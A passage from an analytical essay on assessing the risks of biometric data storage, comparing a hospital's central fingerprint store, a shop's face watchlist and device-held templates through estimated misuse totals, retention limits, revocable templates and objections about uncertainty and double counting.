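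Woodruff and colleagues note that this doesn't protect against someone who has the device in hand, and that police may be able to make a person unlock a phone with a finger even when they couldn't demand a password. Account recovery is another weak point. If a user who loses her phone can get back in by sending a selfie for a server to match, the operator has rebuilt the central store it meant to avoid.

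When a central store is unavoidable, storing revocable templates can shorten the useful life of whatever leaks. If every misuse depended on the stolen template, and the hospital cancelled all templates within a year, the hospital's total would fall from 36 to about 1. If thieves could rebuild a working fingerprint in half of the cases, it would fall only to about 19. Given the laboratory attacks on stored templates, the second figure is a more cautious basis for planning.

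**Retention limits.** The total of 36 assumes that the hospital deletes people's prints when they leave. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the hospital keeps their prints, after 20 years the file covers 15,000 people, two-thirds of whom no longer work there, and the total rises to about 73. Some systems can delete biometrics almost at once, such as Woodruff and colleagues' example of an issuer that takes a biometric once, to check who is receiving a certificate, and then relies on non-biometric credentials. They warn that deletion is hard to guarantee, which is a reason to prefer not collecting the data.

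Where the main danger is unmasking, retention should come before revocable templates, because cancelling a template leaves the photograph usable.

**Requiring a second factor** protects people only against impersonation, and only at services that ask for the other factor. If half of all misuse took place at the hospital's own doors and cabinets, requiring a badge as well as a fingerprint there would cut the total from 36 to 18.

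The hospital should prepare remediation before any leak. It should decide how staff would log in without fingerprints the morning after, record whether it stores images or templates so that it can tell people which of them leaked, and keep current contact details for everyone on file. Remediation comes last because it starts after the copies have leaked, but it is still necessary because every other measure can fail.

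The shop can use few of these safeguards. Suspected thieves won't carry their own templates or present a second factor, and cancelling a template achieves little while staff keep the photograph. The shop can immediately delete the faces of visitors who don't match, remove people from the watchlist after a short period, and prepare a procedure for customers it has wrongly accused. Its only other way to limit the harm is not to run a watchlist, and an operator with so few safeguards available needs a much better reason to collect faces.

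A central store also makes a system easier to repurpose. One of the Council of Europe's examples is a system that recognises faces for logins and ends up searching a concert crowd for petty criminals. An operator with labelled photographs on a server can make that change over a weekend. If the templates are on 5,000 separate phones, the operator would have to collect the faces again, and people would have a chance to object.

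Some of these steps can be rules instead of items to score. An organisation could ban central biometric storage whenever a device or card can do the same job, and it could follow that rule without estimating any of the five terms. Scores are better for the cases the rule leaves open, where neither would work and the organisation has to choose between a central store and using no biometrics.

### Services people would lose

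If a risk assessment counts decades of possible misuse, almost any biometric system can look unacceptable, and rejecting those systems would take away services that help people. Supporters of iris scans in refugee camps point out that the scans work for people without phones and prevent some duplicate registrations. India's fingerprint payments and fingerprint vaccination records for babies would be at risk too.

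Risk assessments should count benefits over the same period as harms. The hospital's 36 incidents over 20 years average 1.8 a year. If fingerprints prevented two serious incidents a year compared with badges, perhaps because nurses lend each other badges to open drug cabinets, the central store would be better than badges alone. But cards that match the print would prevent most of the same incidents and cause only 0.4 incidents in 20 years. A fair assessment compares a system with the next safest way of providing the service, not just with having no service.

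The objection still holds when no safer design works. Requiring a recent phone excludes people who can't afford one, so Woodruff and colleagues advise designers to check whether the cheapest devices can do the job. A newborn can't carry a device, and parents lose cards. A clinic may reasonably decide that a central store is worth the risk, and should then put more effort into revocable templates and early deletion. If it needs recognition for only a year or two, it might also choose a face over a fingerprint, because children's faces change quickly and a leak would lose its value sooner.

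### Counting one fact twice

Another objection is that assessors already count permanence under other headings. In the Council of Europe's method, the duration of a harm comes under scope, and whether anyone can repair it comes under reversibility. Suppose an organisation rates each part of severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ratings. A leak rated 2 for scale, 2 for scope and 4, the worst rating, for reversibility scores 16. If the assessor then raises the scope to 4 because the effects last a lifetime, the score doubles to 32 with no new information about the leak.

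However, how long a harm lasts is different from whether it can be repaired. An error in a credit file can do damage for ten years even though it could be repaired at any time, while the shop's false accusation is over in minutes but can't be repaired. The two ratings overlap when a harm lasts because nobody can repair it, as with a leaked face.

Assessors can avoid counting irrevocability twice by estimating how long the harm will last with the best available remedy, and using that number once. If a bank can stop accepting a face within a month, the harm lasts a month. If no remedy exists, it lasts as long as the face remains recognisable. Neither case needs a separate score for reversibility. Quasi-option value should likewise be counted only once.

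The checklist for digital identification carries a similar risk if reviewers turn it into a scoring system, which Woodruff and colleagues suggest as a possible use. The hospital's store would lose points for using a server, keeping a permanent record and creating a new biometric database, which are largely the same fact. The checklist doesn't have this problem when reviewers use it as a list of questions.

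### Numbers nobody has measured

The hospital's figure of 36 comes from multiplying guesses. If the yearly chance of a leak is between a third of a percent and 3%, yearly misuse is between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300, and the useful life is between 13 and 40 years, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 300. That range includes the totals for the phones and the shop, so the calculation can't show which of the three systems is worst.

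Qualitative ratings contain the same guesses, though, and make them harder to see. A reader can't tell from a severity rating of 3 whether the assessor assumed five years of misuse or 40. If the assumptions are written as numbers, others can challenge them and the organisation can correct them as evidence arrives. The Council of Europe recommends reviewing an assessment throughout the life of a system. Good reasons for a review include a new attack on templates, a breach at a similar organisation or a proposal to use the data for another purpose.

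Reporting the value at which a decision would change is often more useful than reporting a single total. Stolen fingerprints will almost certainly stay useful for two years, but whether they stay useful for 24 is very uncertain, and an honest assessment would make clear that the comparison between the hospital and the shop depends on it.

Uncertainty also matters less when an organisation compares two designs for the same data. Yearly misuse, useful life and harm per misuse are the same for a fingerprint stolen from the hospital's server and one taken from a lost card, so they cancel out. The comparison then depends only on the number of prints each design would leak, about 910 for the central store and 10 for the cards. For the central store to be safer, its chance of a leak would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 a year, or the cards would have to be about 90 times easier to lose and break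 into than assumed.
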